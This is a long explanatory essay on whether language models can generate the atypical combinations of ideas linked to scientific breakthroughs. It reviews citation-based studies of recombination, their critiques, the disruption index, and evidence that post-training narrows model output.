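# Can language models produce the unusual combinations of ideas behind scientific breakthroughs?

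## The argument that discoveries combine old ideas, and why it matters for language models

Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ideas, methods or findings. A standard example is William Harvey's account of the heart as a pump. Hearts and pumps were both familiar, but connecting them was new. Many economists and psychologists regard recombination as a main source of new ideas in science, business and art. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that covers nearly every field of research, so they have more material to recombine than any scientist. But they learn by predicting which words usually follow which, and this is a reason to doubt that they will combine the material in unusual ways.

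In a 2023 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised more or less the whole of human knowledge but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. Amodei had no full answer. He thought that models made the connections an ordinary person would make, and that they knew a great deal of biology but lacked the skill to put it together. The economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). In 2023 he had joked that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel told him that nobody had offered a good answer.

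Patel's factual claim no longer holds. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a note of March 2026 in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. But a model can solve a hard problem with the tools that specialists already use on it. The doubt about unusual combinations survives such cases, and as an argument it runs like this:

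1. Breakthroughs depend on atypical combinations, meaning pairs of sources or concepts that occur together less often in the literature than chance would predict. (This fails if breakthroughs mostly come from elsewhere, for instance from replacing a dominant theory.)
2. Models trained to predict text favour conventional combinations, the pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. (This fails if further training or a suitable prompt can undo the preference.)
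3. So language models will rarely make breakthroughs. (This fails, even if both premises are true, when someone can generate ideas in bulk and cheaply pick out the rare good one.)

Most of the statistical support for premise 1 goes back to a 2013 paper by Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* found that papers with a few unusual pairings on a very familiar base were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

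Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In his view, a model that only generates text may produce a good new idea, but the idea is lost because the model can't evaluate it. He exempts systems with a built-in test, such as AlphaProof, whose mathematical steps a computer can check. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern adds that people don't normally ask a model to look for a link between two unrelated facts. Almost all such pairs are useless, so the search would be expensive. Gwern thinks it could still be worthwhile because judging an idea is easier than having it, much as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

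The answer matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. AI laboratories want to automate this research because AI already speeds up the research that makes models more capable, and human safety researchers may not keep pace. Automated researchers that try only the obvious experiments would help least where the field is short of ideas.

### Schumpeter, Mednick and Boden on combination

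The economist Joseph Schumpeter made combination the core of his theory of economic development. "The carrying out of new combinations we call 'enterprise'", he wrote in 1934. A chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System* (2022) opens with this passage and compares the entrepreneur's problem to choosing toppings for a pizza. Arithmetic can give the number of possible combinations, but it can't show which ones people would want to eat.

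In psychology, the idea goes back at least to William James in 1880, and Sarnoff Mednick gave it an influential form in *The associative basis of the creative process* (1962). Mednick defined creative thinking as forming associative elements into new combinations that meet some requirement or are useful, and he held that the more remote the elements are from each other, the more creative the result is. He proposed that each person has a ranking of associations for each concept, ordered by strength. Someone with a steep ranking, in which strength drops quickly, hears "table" and thinks of little besides "chair", while someone with a flat one also thinks of "leg" or "food".

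The mechanism has held up less well than the definition. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, gave 150 students six words and a minute per word to write down whatever came to mind. They then compared the most and least creative thirds, as measured by a test of divergent thinking and by self-report. The rankings were equally steep in both groups, but the creative students produced more associations, and more uncommon ones. An older study in their review found that, among scientists and students, creativity was linked to responses that between 1% and 10% of people gave, not to rarer ones, so remoteness may help only up to a point.

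The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, treats combination as one of three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Harvey did. Exploratory creativity finds out what is possible within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened the field of aromatic chemistry. Boden estimates that the great majority of what even very original scientists do is exploration.

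If she is right, premise 1 covers only part of science. Some researchers reply that almost every major discovery, including Kekulé's kind, is a combination of earlier ideas when examined closely enough. That may be so, but the reply removes most of the argument's content, because every dull paper is then a combination too. The argument then depends on whether a discovery requires an *atypical* combination, which is a question about frequencies, and those can be counted.

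Boden also thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer. A program can join stored concepts "until kingdom come", she wrote, but it is hard to make it generate and prune combinations so that many of those left are valuable. She attributed this difficulty to computers' lack of a rich store of world knowledge. Language models have since acquired something very like that store, so her 2009 explanation is as much a reason for hope as for doubt.

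### How a model learns, and what pulls it towards the probable

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next, minimising the average of −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens). To produce text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so several unlikely tokens make the whole passage very unlikely.

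None of this rules out rare combinations. A base model (one with only pretraining) that predicted text perfectly would occasionally produce an odd pairing of ideas, about as often as people write it. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the odds by raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose one possible next token has a 1% chance and the only other has 99%. The 1% chance falls to about 0.01% at *T* = 0.5 and rises to about 9% at *T* = 2. But a high temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including those that lead to nonsense.

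Companies then post-train the model. They tune it on examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and reward it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. In a review that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025 and credited it with problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning to humans. Such a reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so in principle it does not penalise the model for reaching it through unusual ideas.

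Post-training narrows what models produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. They also tracked OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, and measured how far its answers were from a requested distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after tuning on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on checkable rewards. Raising the sampling temperature, *T*, cannot fix this. On some tasks, the log-probability of GPT-4o's most likely answer was 14 units higher than that of the next. A 70/30 split between the two would require a *T* of about 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or nearly 17, but OpenAI's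 interface allows a maximum of 2.

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes the narrowing to typicality bias in human raters, who systematically favour familiar text and so teach the model to produce it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also points to preference training, citing a study by Liu in which it reduced diversity while tuning on examples preserved it. But Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mistral-7B was a much worse sampler than its base model, even though it had not been trained on human preferences. The two results may be compatible, since Liu counted distinct meanings among answers to questions and Jang's team measured draws from a stated distribution.

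The more useful finding for premise 2 is that the narrowing affects the model's output far more than it affects what the model has learned. When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when they drew answers one at a time. Picking numbers is very different from proposing hypotheses, but the result suggests that a better prompt can still bring out the rarer options.

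The breadth of a language model's training data favors unusual combinations. Uzzi and colleagues connect their results to the "burden of knowledge", the theory that scientists must specialise increasingly as knowledge accumulates. The index they used was adding over 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields. Two findings may never have appeared together only because nobody reads both literatures. A model is trained on both, and its probabilities depend on the prompt. This is probably the weakest spot in premise 2, because a pair that is very rare in print can be a fairly probable answer to the right question.

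It is less clear whether the unusual answer would also be useful. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial network of concepts and asked them for a path between two concepts that used certain links and avoided others. A path scored higher for novelty if it was long and used rare links. It scored for utility only if it obeyed every constraint, and its creativity score was novelty multiplied by utility. As the number of constraints grew, the models failed more by breaking them than by being unoriginal, and the trade-off between novelty and utility persisted in larger models. But the largest model in the comparison of model shapes had 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's size, and "utility" meant obeying rules about letters on a graph. The results are a reason to measure usefulness separately from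 novelty, but they are weak evidence of how commercial models would perform.

### Atypical, novel, diverse and surprising

Studies of machine creativity use these four words almost interchangeably, though they measure different things.

Atypicality measures how often a pair occurs relative to chance, while novelty measures how far an idea departs from what exists. A pair can be atypical and decades old if a handful of authors tried it and nobody followed, and a new theorem can rest on two techniques that appear together in standard textbooks. Boden also distinguishes an idea new to the person who has it from an idea new in history, and a model that reinvents an obscure result has produced only the first kind. A novel idea need not be valuable either. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, treats novelty and value as separate requirements and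 calls novelty without value arbitrary or incoherent.

A set of proposals is *diverse* if the proposals differ from one another. A hundred proposals could each be new to the literature and still all be the same. *Artificial Hivemind*, a study based on 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, found that a single model repeatedly gives similar responses, and that different models' responses are also strikingly similar. Asking five models instead of one may therefore add little diversity.

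How surprising a text is to a language model is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, so improbable texts score high. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, computed it for the abstracts of more than two million papers that came out just after five open models were trained. Odd wording does not seem to explain most of the perplexity, since swapping in synonyms moved the scores by less than half a standard deviation and the models ranked papers almost identically. High-perplexity papers were riskier, over-represented among both the most celebrated work and the most discounted. In the humanities the pattern reversed, and the least surprising work fared best. These results bear on premise 2 because a model is, by definition, unlikely to write text that has high perplexity for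 it.

### Reference lists as traces of ideas

Researchers can count combinations across millions of papers by using reference lists, which nearly every paper has, as a record of what each paper combined. If a paper cites work on magnetism and work on bird migration, it presumably brought the two together. A list of 40 references contains 780 pairs. Uzzi and colleagues counted such pairs by journal, using each journal as a proxy for an area of knowledge, and compared the counts with those from randomly rewired citation networks. The method doesn't require experts to judge the ideas, and it works the same way in chemistry and sociology.

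Reference lists are an incomplete record of the ideas behind a paper. Authors choose what to show, and Uzzi and colleagues themselves note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them. Even a complete reference list for the *Principia* would have left out its most original ingredient. Authors also omit what everyone in their field knows, and they add citations out of courtesy or to satisfy a reviewer. Two works can appear in the same list without the paper ever connecting them. Journals are also a coarse unit, because two distant ideas from the same general-science journal count as one familiar pairing. The link between references and ideas is even weaker for language models. A model can use anything in its training data without citing it, and it can just as easily attach plausible references to an idea that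 did not come from them.

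## The study of 17.9 million papers that linked unusual combinations to high citation

Uzzi and colleagues analysed every research article from 1950 to 2000 in the Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly journals. The papers most likely to be highly cited combined earlier work in mostly conventional ways but included a few unusual combinations.

### How the authors scored a paper

The authors counted how often each pair of journals occurred in the reference lists of all papers from the same year.

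The raw count can't show whether a pair is unusual, because two heavily cited journals will often meet by accident. To estimate how often, the authors shuffled the citations. Picture each citation as an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. A program repeatedly took two arrows and swapped their targets, but only if both arrows began in the same year and ended in the same year. Afterwards every paper still had the same number of references, and the same number of citations with the same timing, but its sources were otherwise random. The authors made ten such networks, each with 302 million citations, and counted the journal pairs in all of them. The z-score of a pair is

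z = (observed − expected) / σ

where *observed* is the real count, *expected* is the average count in the ten shuffled networks, and σ is the standard deviation of those ten counts. A conventional pair has a positive z-score and an atypical pair has a negative one.

Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017), in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, work through a 1995 article from *Applied Geography* on the hazard of tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. The database held ten of its 22 references, which makes 45 pairs. These are some of them, with counts for all papers of that year:

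| Journal pair | Observed | Expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monthly Weather Review* with itself | 28,685 | 69.0 | 3,252.7 |
| *International Journal of Climatology* with itself | 402 | 0.1 | 1,339.7 |
| *Nature* and *Journal of Climate* | 2,720 | 1,392.0 | 47.3 |
| *Geographical Analysis* and *Journal of Climate* | 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| *New Zealand Journal of Geology and Geophysics* and *Journal of Climate* | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
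| *Nature* and *Australian Meteorological Magazine* | 89 | 95.5 | −0.9 |
| *Geographical Analysis* and *Monthly Weather Review* | 2 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| *Nature* and *Geographical Analysis* | 30 | 138.9 | −8.8 |
| *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* | 2,226 | 3,779.3 | −24.6 |

*Nature* was cited together with *Journal of Climate* about as often as with *Monthly Weather Review*, but the first pair is conventional and the second atypical because their expected counts differ. In the shuffled networks, *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* appeared together 3,779 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 63, so the real count of 2,226 is nearly 25 standard deviations below that average.

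The authors reduced each paper's list of z-scores to two numbers. The median measures conventionality, or how familiar most of the paper's pairs are. The 10th percentile measures tail novelty, which a paper has if this number is below zero. The cyclone paper has tail novelty because the 10th percentile of its 45 scores is close to the fifth lowest, and at least six of them are negative. That count includes two pairs from the table twice, since each occurs twice in the paper's references.

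The titles in that reference list show that the score can be a poor measure of how unusual a combination of ideas is. The most atypical pair in the table joins two papers on nearly the same subject. The *Nature* article is about the Southern Oscillation, a climate cycle, and the formation of cyclones in the western tropical Pacific, and one of the two *Monthly Weather Review* articles is about the same oscillation and cyclones in the northwest Pacific. The article that least fits the list's subject is one on transport networks from *Geographical Analysis*, but its pairing with the cyclone papers in *Monthly Weather Review* scores only −1.4.

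Part of the trouble is that *Nature* publishes work from every field, so pairing it with a weather journal is weak evidence of a paper's topic. Another part is that a z-score measures how confidently one can say that a pair falls short of chance, not how far it falls short. *Geographical Analysis* and *Monthly Weather Review* were paired about a third as often as chance would predict, and *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* 59% as often, but the second pair has a far more extreme score because its counts are larger. A very high score can also rest on a single pairing in the shuffled networks. The *International Journal of Climatology* was paired with itself once in ten shuffled networks, an expected count of 0.1, which gives a σ of 0.3 and so a z-score of 1,340.

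### The mix that did best

Most science is highly conventional by this measure. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median z-score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% had tail novelty. *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2015) compared the decades from the 1950s to the 1990s and found that conventionality rose and tail novelty fell throughout. Some of the rise may be arithmetic, since z-scores grow with the number of citations even if the ratio of observed to expected stays the same.

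Uzzi and colleagues then sorted papers into four categories by whether they had a conventional core, meaning a median in the upper half of all medians, and whether they had tail novelty. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations received within eight years, so a category with no advantage would have a hit rate of 5%.

*Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (Boyack and Klavans, 2014) repeated the analysis on 12 million articles and conference papers in Scopus, a rival index. Boyack and Klavans replaced the shuffled networks with a formula that estimates the frequencies expected by chance from each journal's totals. They used the 5th percentile for tail novelty because it matched the original distribution better. The table shows both sets of results, with Mukherjee and colleagues' later nicknames for the categories.

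| Category | Uzzi and colleagues: share of papers | Uzzi and colleagues: hit rate | Boyack and Klavans: share of papers | Boyack and Klavans: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional core with tail novelty ("Darwin's Tower") | 6.7% | 9.11% | 9.5% | 9.59% |
| Conventional core only ("Accepted Wisdom") | 44% | 5.82% | 40.5% | 4.33% |
| Tail novelty only ("Avant-garde") | 26% | 5.33% | 30.6% | 6.59% |
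| Neither ("Platypus") | 23% | 2.05% | 19.4% | 2.05% |

In the original data, papers with unusual combinations but no conventional core were barely more likely than average to be highly cited. The name "Darwin's Tower" refers to *On the Origin of Species*, which begins with the familiar breeding of dogs, cattle and birds before presenting the new theory.

Very few papers have a median below zero, so nearly all the "Avant-garde" papers must also consist mostly of conventional pairs, though less conventional than average. The study therefore provides little evidence about work that is atypical throughout, because scientists hardly publish any.

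Multiplying each category's share of papers by its hit rate shows that about 60% of hit papers in the original data had no tail novelty, and only 12% came from the category with the highest hit rate. The original shares are somewhat uncertain, because the two categories with tail novelty add up to 33% of papers, not the 41% that the authors report elsewhere. In the Scopus data, 42% of hits had no tail novelty. So even if citations were a perfect measure of breakthroughs, a large share of breakthroughs would have needed no atypical combination of journals. The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1, that atypical combinations raise the odds of a breakthrough.

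The pattern held up in the authors' own checks. It appeared in every decade from 1950 to 2000, and for hits defined as the top 1% or 10% of papers by citations. It also held when they measured tail novelty at the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile, but the link with citations disappeared from the 30th percentile. The advantage therefore belongs to papers in which a small minority of pairs are atypical. When the authors split papers into 33 groups by conventionality and number of authors, and compared papers within the same field, those with tail novelty had a higher hit rate in every group. The hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality and fell only above that range.

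Tail novelty was more common in papers with more authors, appearing in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two and 49.7% of papers by three or more. The distribution of median z-scores was much the same for all three groups. Larger teams also had more hits than smaller ones at almost any mix of conventionality and novelty. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that a team can keep its depth in one area while a member brings in ideas from another.

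### A smaller advantage in later decades

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the original method on nearly 38 million papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph, an openly available index. The same category had the highest hit rate in all six decades they could test, but its advantage was smaller. For papers from the 1990s, its hit rate was 7.85%, compared with 9.11% in the Web of Science. They think the larger sample may have changed which papers count as hits.

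The advantage has also shrunk over time. In their data, the hit rate of the best category fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s, or from about 1.8 times the average to 1.5 times. They suggest that ties to a field's established canon now matter more for reaching the top of the citation ranking. They left out the 2010s because those papers had had too little time to collect citations, so the data end well before researchers began to write with language models.

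Mukherjee and colleagues took the hit papers of 1980 and followed their most atypical journal pairs until 2000. On average, the pairs were still atypical twenty years later, even though successful papers had used them. But the pairs varied more by then, with some becoming conventional and others staying rare. The researchers thought it was probably impossible to tell in 1980 which pairs would catch on.

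### Whether journal pairs measure ideas

Boyack and Klavans reproduced the result but doubted its interpretation. They found that 20 of the 58,020 journals in their data appeared in 15.9% of all pairings. Three general-science journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4% of the atypical pairings. This is the problem with the cyclone paper on a large scale. A paper can gain tail novelty by citing a prominent article in its own specialty that was published in *Nature*. If papers on fashionable topics cite *Nature* more and also attract more citations, the link between tail novelty and hits could partly reflect fashion.

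Boyack and Klavans also found that a journal's profile depended heavily on its field. Among the 20 largest journals, the six physics journals had mostly conventional pairings. The biochemistry journals and most of the medical ones combined conventional and atypical pairings, as the best category does. Biochemistry is also a heavily cited field, so some of the mix's apparent advantage may come from the field itself. When they took the top 5% of papers by citations within each discipline, the best and worst categories stayed the same, but the gap between them shrank considerably.

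Uzzi and colleagues ranked the four categories by hit rate within each of 243 fields, defining hits by the field's own citation counts. The mixed category came first in 64.4% of fields. Uzzi and colleagues regard this as evidence of a nearly universal pattern, while Boyack and Klavans point out that it is far from 100%. With four categories, chance alone would put the mixed one first in about 25% of fields, so the pattern is real but has many exceptions. Mukherjee and colleagues add that it holds in the fields with the most scientists, and therefore for the large majority of papers.

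Geography, the field of the cyclone paper, may be one of the exceptions. In their 2017 chapter, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the mix does not lead to high impact there, but their argument is weak. They point out that geography papers are less conventional and less cited than papers in physics and economics, which doesn't show whether geography papers with the mix are cited more than those without it.

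A harder problem is what counts as "chance". The shuffling ignores disciplines, so a physics paper can lose a reference to quantum chemistry and receive one to entomology. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) showed how unrealistic this is, using a set of applied physics papers from 1985. The set contained one reference to work on genetics and heredity before shuffling, and 1,496 after a single shuffle across the whole Web of Science. In reality, about 80% of references in the physical sciences, and 90% in the life sciences, stay within the same broad area. A paper's high median z-score may therefore reflect little more than citations within its own field.

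Bradley and colleagues then shuffled citations only within a discipline, using 1,000 simulations instead of ten. The resulting networks were roughly twice as close to the real data, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. When they analysed the whole Web of Science together, they got the original result. Within disciplines it broke down:

- In immunology and metabolism, a conventional core without tail novelty had the highest hit rate for the top 1% of papers from 1995. Conventionality was strongly linked to hits, but novelty was not.
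- In applied physics, novelty mattered more than conventionality. Papers with tail novelty and a less conventional core did best in 1995, though the original mix was ahead in 1985 and 2005 when hits were the top 10%.

The change of baseline explains most of the difference, not the improved sampling. In immunology, changing the baseline reversed the sign of 28.6% of the journal pairs, turning atypical pairs into conventional ones or vice versa. Three disciplines are too few to show what is typical, and Bradley and colleagues warn that their own model of chance may also be poor. But their result is the most damaging of those discussed here, because the original finding may describe how papers relate to science as a whole and explain little about why a paper succeeds among its direct competitors.

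The measure remains popular anyway. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) uses ready-made scores from a public database and classifies a paper as novel if its 10th-percentile score is below zero.

### Novelty or interdisciplinarity

If an atypical pair mostly means that a paper cites two distant fields, the index measures interdisciplinarity, which is different from novelty. Two fields can be combined so regularly that nobody finds it surprising, and a new idea can join neighbouring parts of one specialty.

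Uzzi and colleagues compared their scores with the Web of Science's field labels. Pairs of journals from different fields had lower z-scores, but only 40.1% of them were atypical. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* have different labels, but their z-score is 3,386 because geneticists often cite both. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research*, which also have different labels, have a z-score of −121.

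This rules out simply equating novelty with crossing a field boundary, but it is a weaker answer to Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *A bridge over troubled water*, compared the index with a graded measure, disparity, which is the average distance between the subfields that a paper cites. It used 231,450 physics articles and replaced journals with the detailed subject codes that physicists assign to their papers. Novelty in Uzzi's sense was highly correlated with disparity. Some correlation is inevitable because both measures start from how often two subfields are cited together. Uzzi's index uses the distant end of a paper's pairs, while disparity uses the average.

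In *New and atypical combinations* (2020), the same team also checked novelty indicators against articles connected with Nobel Prizes and milestones chosen by the American Physical Society. They again concluded that atypicality "overlaps with interdisciplinarity", and recommended that policymakers reassess evidence based on such measures. This complicates using the measures to judge language models, because a model that proposed applying economics to immunology would score well whether or not the proposal contained a new idea.

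The 2018 study's findings match those of Uzzi and colleagues in one respect. The most cited physics papers tended to combine one subfield, which dominated their references, with knowledge from other subfields that was not too remote.

### Late recognition, citations and cause

Eight years of citations may be too few to judge unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter definition, counting a paper as novel only if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs of journals that were otherwise far apart. Their sample was 661,643 papers from 2001, according to Fontana and colleagues. Novel papers were riskier, in that their citation counts varied more. They were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period, and recognition often came late. Other fields cited them significantly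 more, but their home field did not. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

If some of that recognition arrives after the eighth year, Uzzi and colleagues underestimated the value of novelty, perhaps most of all for papers without a conventional core. However, Wang and colleagues' definition of novelty also has problems. Fontana and colleagues applied it to their physics papers and found nearly the same distribution in the real citation network as in a shuffled one. At least in physics, much of what it measures may simply reflect how many references papers have and how large each subfield is. The definition also excludes any combination that somebody has tried even once before, however strange it is.

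Citations are an imperfect sign of a breakthrough, because review articles, standard methods and notorious errors can also collect many of them. A conventional core may attract citations simply because many people work in the area and need something to cite. Uzzi and colleagues themselves mention the advantage of being in the mainstream of current research. The result also depends on the measure used. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) accepts that mixed papers are cited most, but reports that highly atypical papers are the most likely to disrupt, meaning that later work cites them without citing their sources.

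None of these studies shows that atypical combinations *cause* success. Uzzi and colleagues controlled for a paper's field, number of authors and, in one check, number of references, but not for the scientists' ability, funding or reputation. A strong laboratory might read more widely and also do better experiments, and its papers would then have both tail novelty and many citations even if the wide reading contributed nothing. Authors who believe they have an important result may also write for a broad audience and add references from other fields at the end. An author or a chatbot could even raise a paper's tail novelty by inserting a few stray references, without improving the paper.

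The databases also contain only papers whose ideas survived their authors' doubts, experiments and peer review. The success rate of unusual ideas when people first have them must therefore be far lower than the 9% hit rate among published papers. This lower rate is the relevant one for a language model that produces ideas in bulk.

### Surprising contents and surprising contexts

Feng Shi and James Evans tried to measure ideas more directly in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023). They separated a paper's contents, represented by its keywords, from its contexts, represented by the journals it cites. Their model used the existing literature to estimate how likely each new paper's combination of keywords was, and did the same for its combination of journals. The less likely the combination, the more surprising they considered it. Across tens of millions of papers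 and patents, they found that surprise in contents and in contexts was associated with being in the top 10% by citations.

Separating context from content helps with cases like the cyclone paper. Its context may be somewhat surprising because it cites *Nature* alongside *Monthly Weather Review*, but its content, "cyclone" and "Southern Oscillation", is not. The model also handles whole sets of keywords or journals, whereas Uzzi and colleagues could only look at two journals at a time. It does not establish causation, and it still relies on citations to decide which papers mattered.

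Shi and Evans found that surprising papers most often came from scientists in one field who took their way of solving problems to a distant field and published the result for the audience there. Such papers came less often from researchers with varied careers or teams with varied members. This qualifies the earlier finding on teams, because it suggests that bringing different specialists together matters less than a scientist taking a method to a field that lacks it. It also suggests asking a language model to take a method that works in one field and search a distant one for an open problem the method could solve, which is more specific than asking it to be original.

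## Whether breakthroughs come from combining ideas or from replacing them

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Innovation by Displacement* that breakthroughs mostly come from replacing a dominant idea. If they are right, Premise 1 fails. One idea can replace another only if both do the same job, as a candle and a light bulb do. A light bulb and a lampshade complement each other, so neither replaces the other. A combination of distant ideas usually does a new job, so Li, Lin and Wu expect it to leave the old ideas in place. In their example, a television combined with a microwave oven would be new, but people would still buy ordinary televisions and microwaves.

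### How the disruption index works

Li and colleagues measure replacement with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents in 2017. Wu and two other researchers adapted it to scientific papers in 2019. The formula is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. The index runs from −1 to 1. The reasoning behind it is that researchers stop citing the older sources when the new work has made them unnecessary.

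Suppose that 60 later papers cite a work alone, 20 cite it together with one of its references, and 120 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 0.2, which is high, since only about 5% of papers score above 0.02. If the work had also cited a popular statistics textbook that another 1,800 later papers cite, Nₖ would rise to 1,920 and D would fall to 0.02, even though the idea would be the same.

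A few references usually receive most of the citations, so Li and colleagues approximate the index as D ≈ d / (1 + b), where d is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) divided by the paper's own citation count, and b is the citation count of its most-cited reference divided by the paper's own. In the first example, d is 40/80, or 0.5. If the most-cited reference has 120 citations, b is 1.5 and D is again 0.2. On this reading, the index mainly measures whether a paper draws citations away from its most-cited reference.

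### Atypical papers scored lower on disruption

Li and colleagues measured tail novelty by each paper's 10th-percentile z-score, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means atypical. Across 41 million articles, the average disruption index fell as atypicality rose. The same was true in science and engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, and within each period, team size and citation level. With so many papers, almost any relation is statistically significant, and they plot averages, which don't show how much individual papers vary.

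The pattern could simply mean that some scientists prefer one kind of work and some the other. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025) tested this by comparing two versions of the same paper, such as a conference paper and the journal article that grew out of it. It used 3,382 papers, and the newest version of the analysis uses 2,461. The slope is −0.0009 in both, so a version with an atypicality score 10 points higher had a disruption index 0.009 lower. That difference is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is nearly half of the 0.02 that puts a paper in the top 5%.

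This comparison is weaker than it looks. One of the pairs is a 1999 conference paper with 11 references and its journal version with 47, and the textbook example shows that a longer reference list can lower the index by itself. Two versions of a paper also contain mostly the same idea, so a difference between their scores probably comes from how people cite them and has little to do with what the idea replaced.

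A repeat of the analysis used a measure that doesn't depend on journals. Language models represented the fields of a paper's references as points in a space, and the measure was the largest distance between any two points. The relation was again negative. But a longer reference list has more chances to contain a distant pair, so this measure doesn't remove the effect of list length either.

Their evidence about topics is better. Among papers with at least 500 citations, they compared each title and abstract with those of the paper's most-cited reference. Where the disruption index was positive, papers with higher scores were closer in topic to that reference. The match rose by 65 percentile points from the least to the most disruptive papers, or by 29 after controls for field, period, team size, citations and publication dates. The most atypical papers were about 13 points less similar to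 their top reference than the least atypical ones. So disruptive papers tend to work on the same problem as a famous predecessor, while atypical papers tend to apply a famous idea to a different topic.

### Turing, Watson and Crick

In 2019, twenty scientists from nine disciplines named papers that broke with earlier work and papers that extended it. The papers that broke with earlier work had an average disruption index of 0.21, and those that extended it had an average of −0.011. The table shows six of the ten papers that the scientists most often named as disruptive. A positive atypicality score means the paper has tail novelty.

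| Breakthrough | Most-cited reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double helix (Watson and Crick, 1953) | Pauling and Corey's triple helix | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Chaos theory (Lorenz, 1963) | Rayleigh on convection | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Theory of computation (Turing, 1936) | Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Small-world networks (Watts and Strogatz, 1998) | Milgram's small-world experiment | 0.53 | 46.09 |
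| Topic modelling of text (Blei and colleagues, 2003) | An earlier text classifier | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Simulated annealing (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1983) | The Metropolis algorithm | 0.29 | 17.36 |

Li and colleagues' main example is Alan Turing's paper, which defined computation by describing a simple machine that follows rules. The paper scores as conventional because Turing cited only seven works, all mainstream logic and mathematics by Gödel, Church, Kleene, Hilbert and others. Li and colleagues argue that it succeeded by replacing Gödel's symbolic treatment of the problem with a mechanical one.

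Turing's paper is weaker evidence against recombination than they suggest. It joined formal logic to the idea of a machine, which was an unusual pairing in 1936. The atypicality score doesn't capture this pairing because he cited nothing about machines. The paper is therefore a breakthrough with conventional references, but the argument about language models concerns unusual combinations of ideas. "Replacing" also overstates the change, since Gödel's theorems are still true and logicians still use them.

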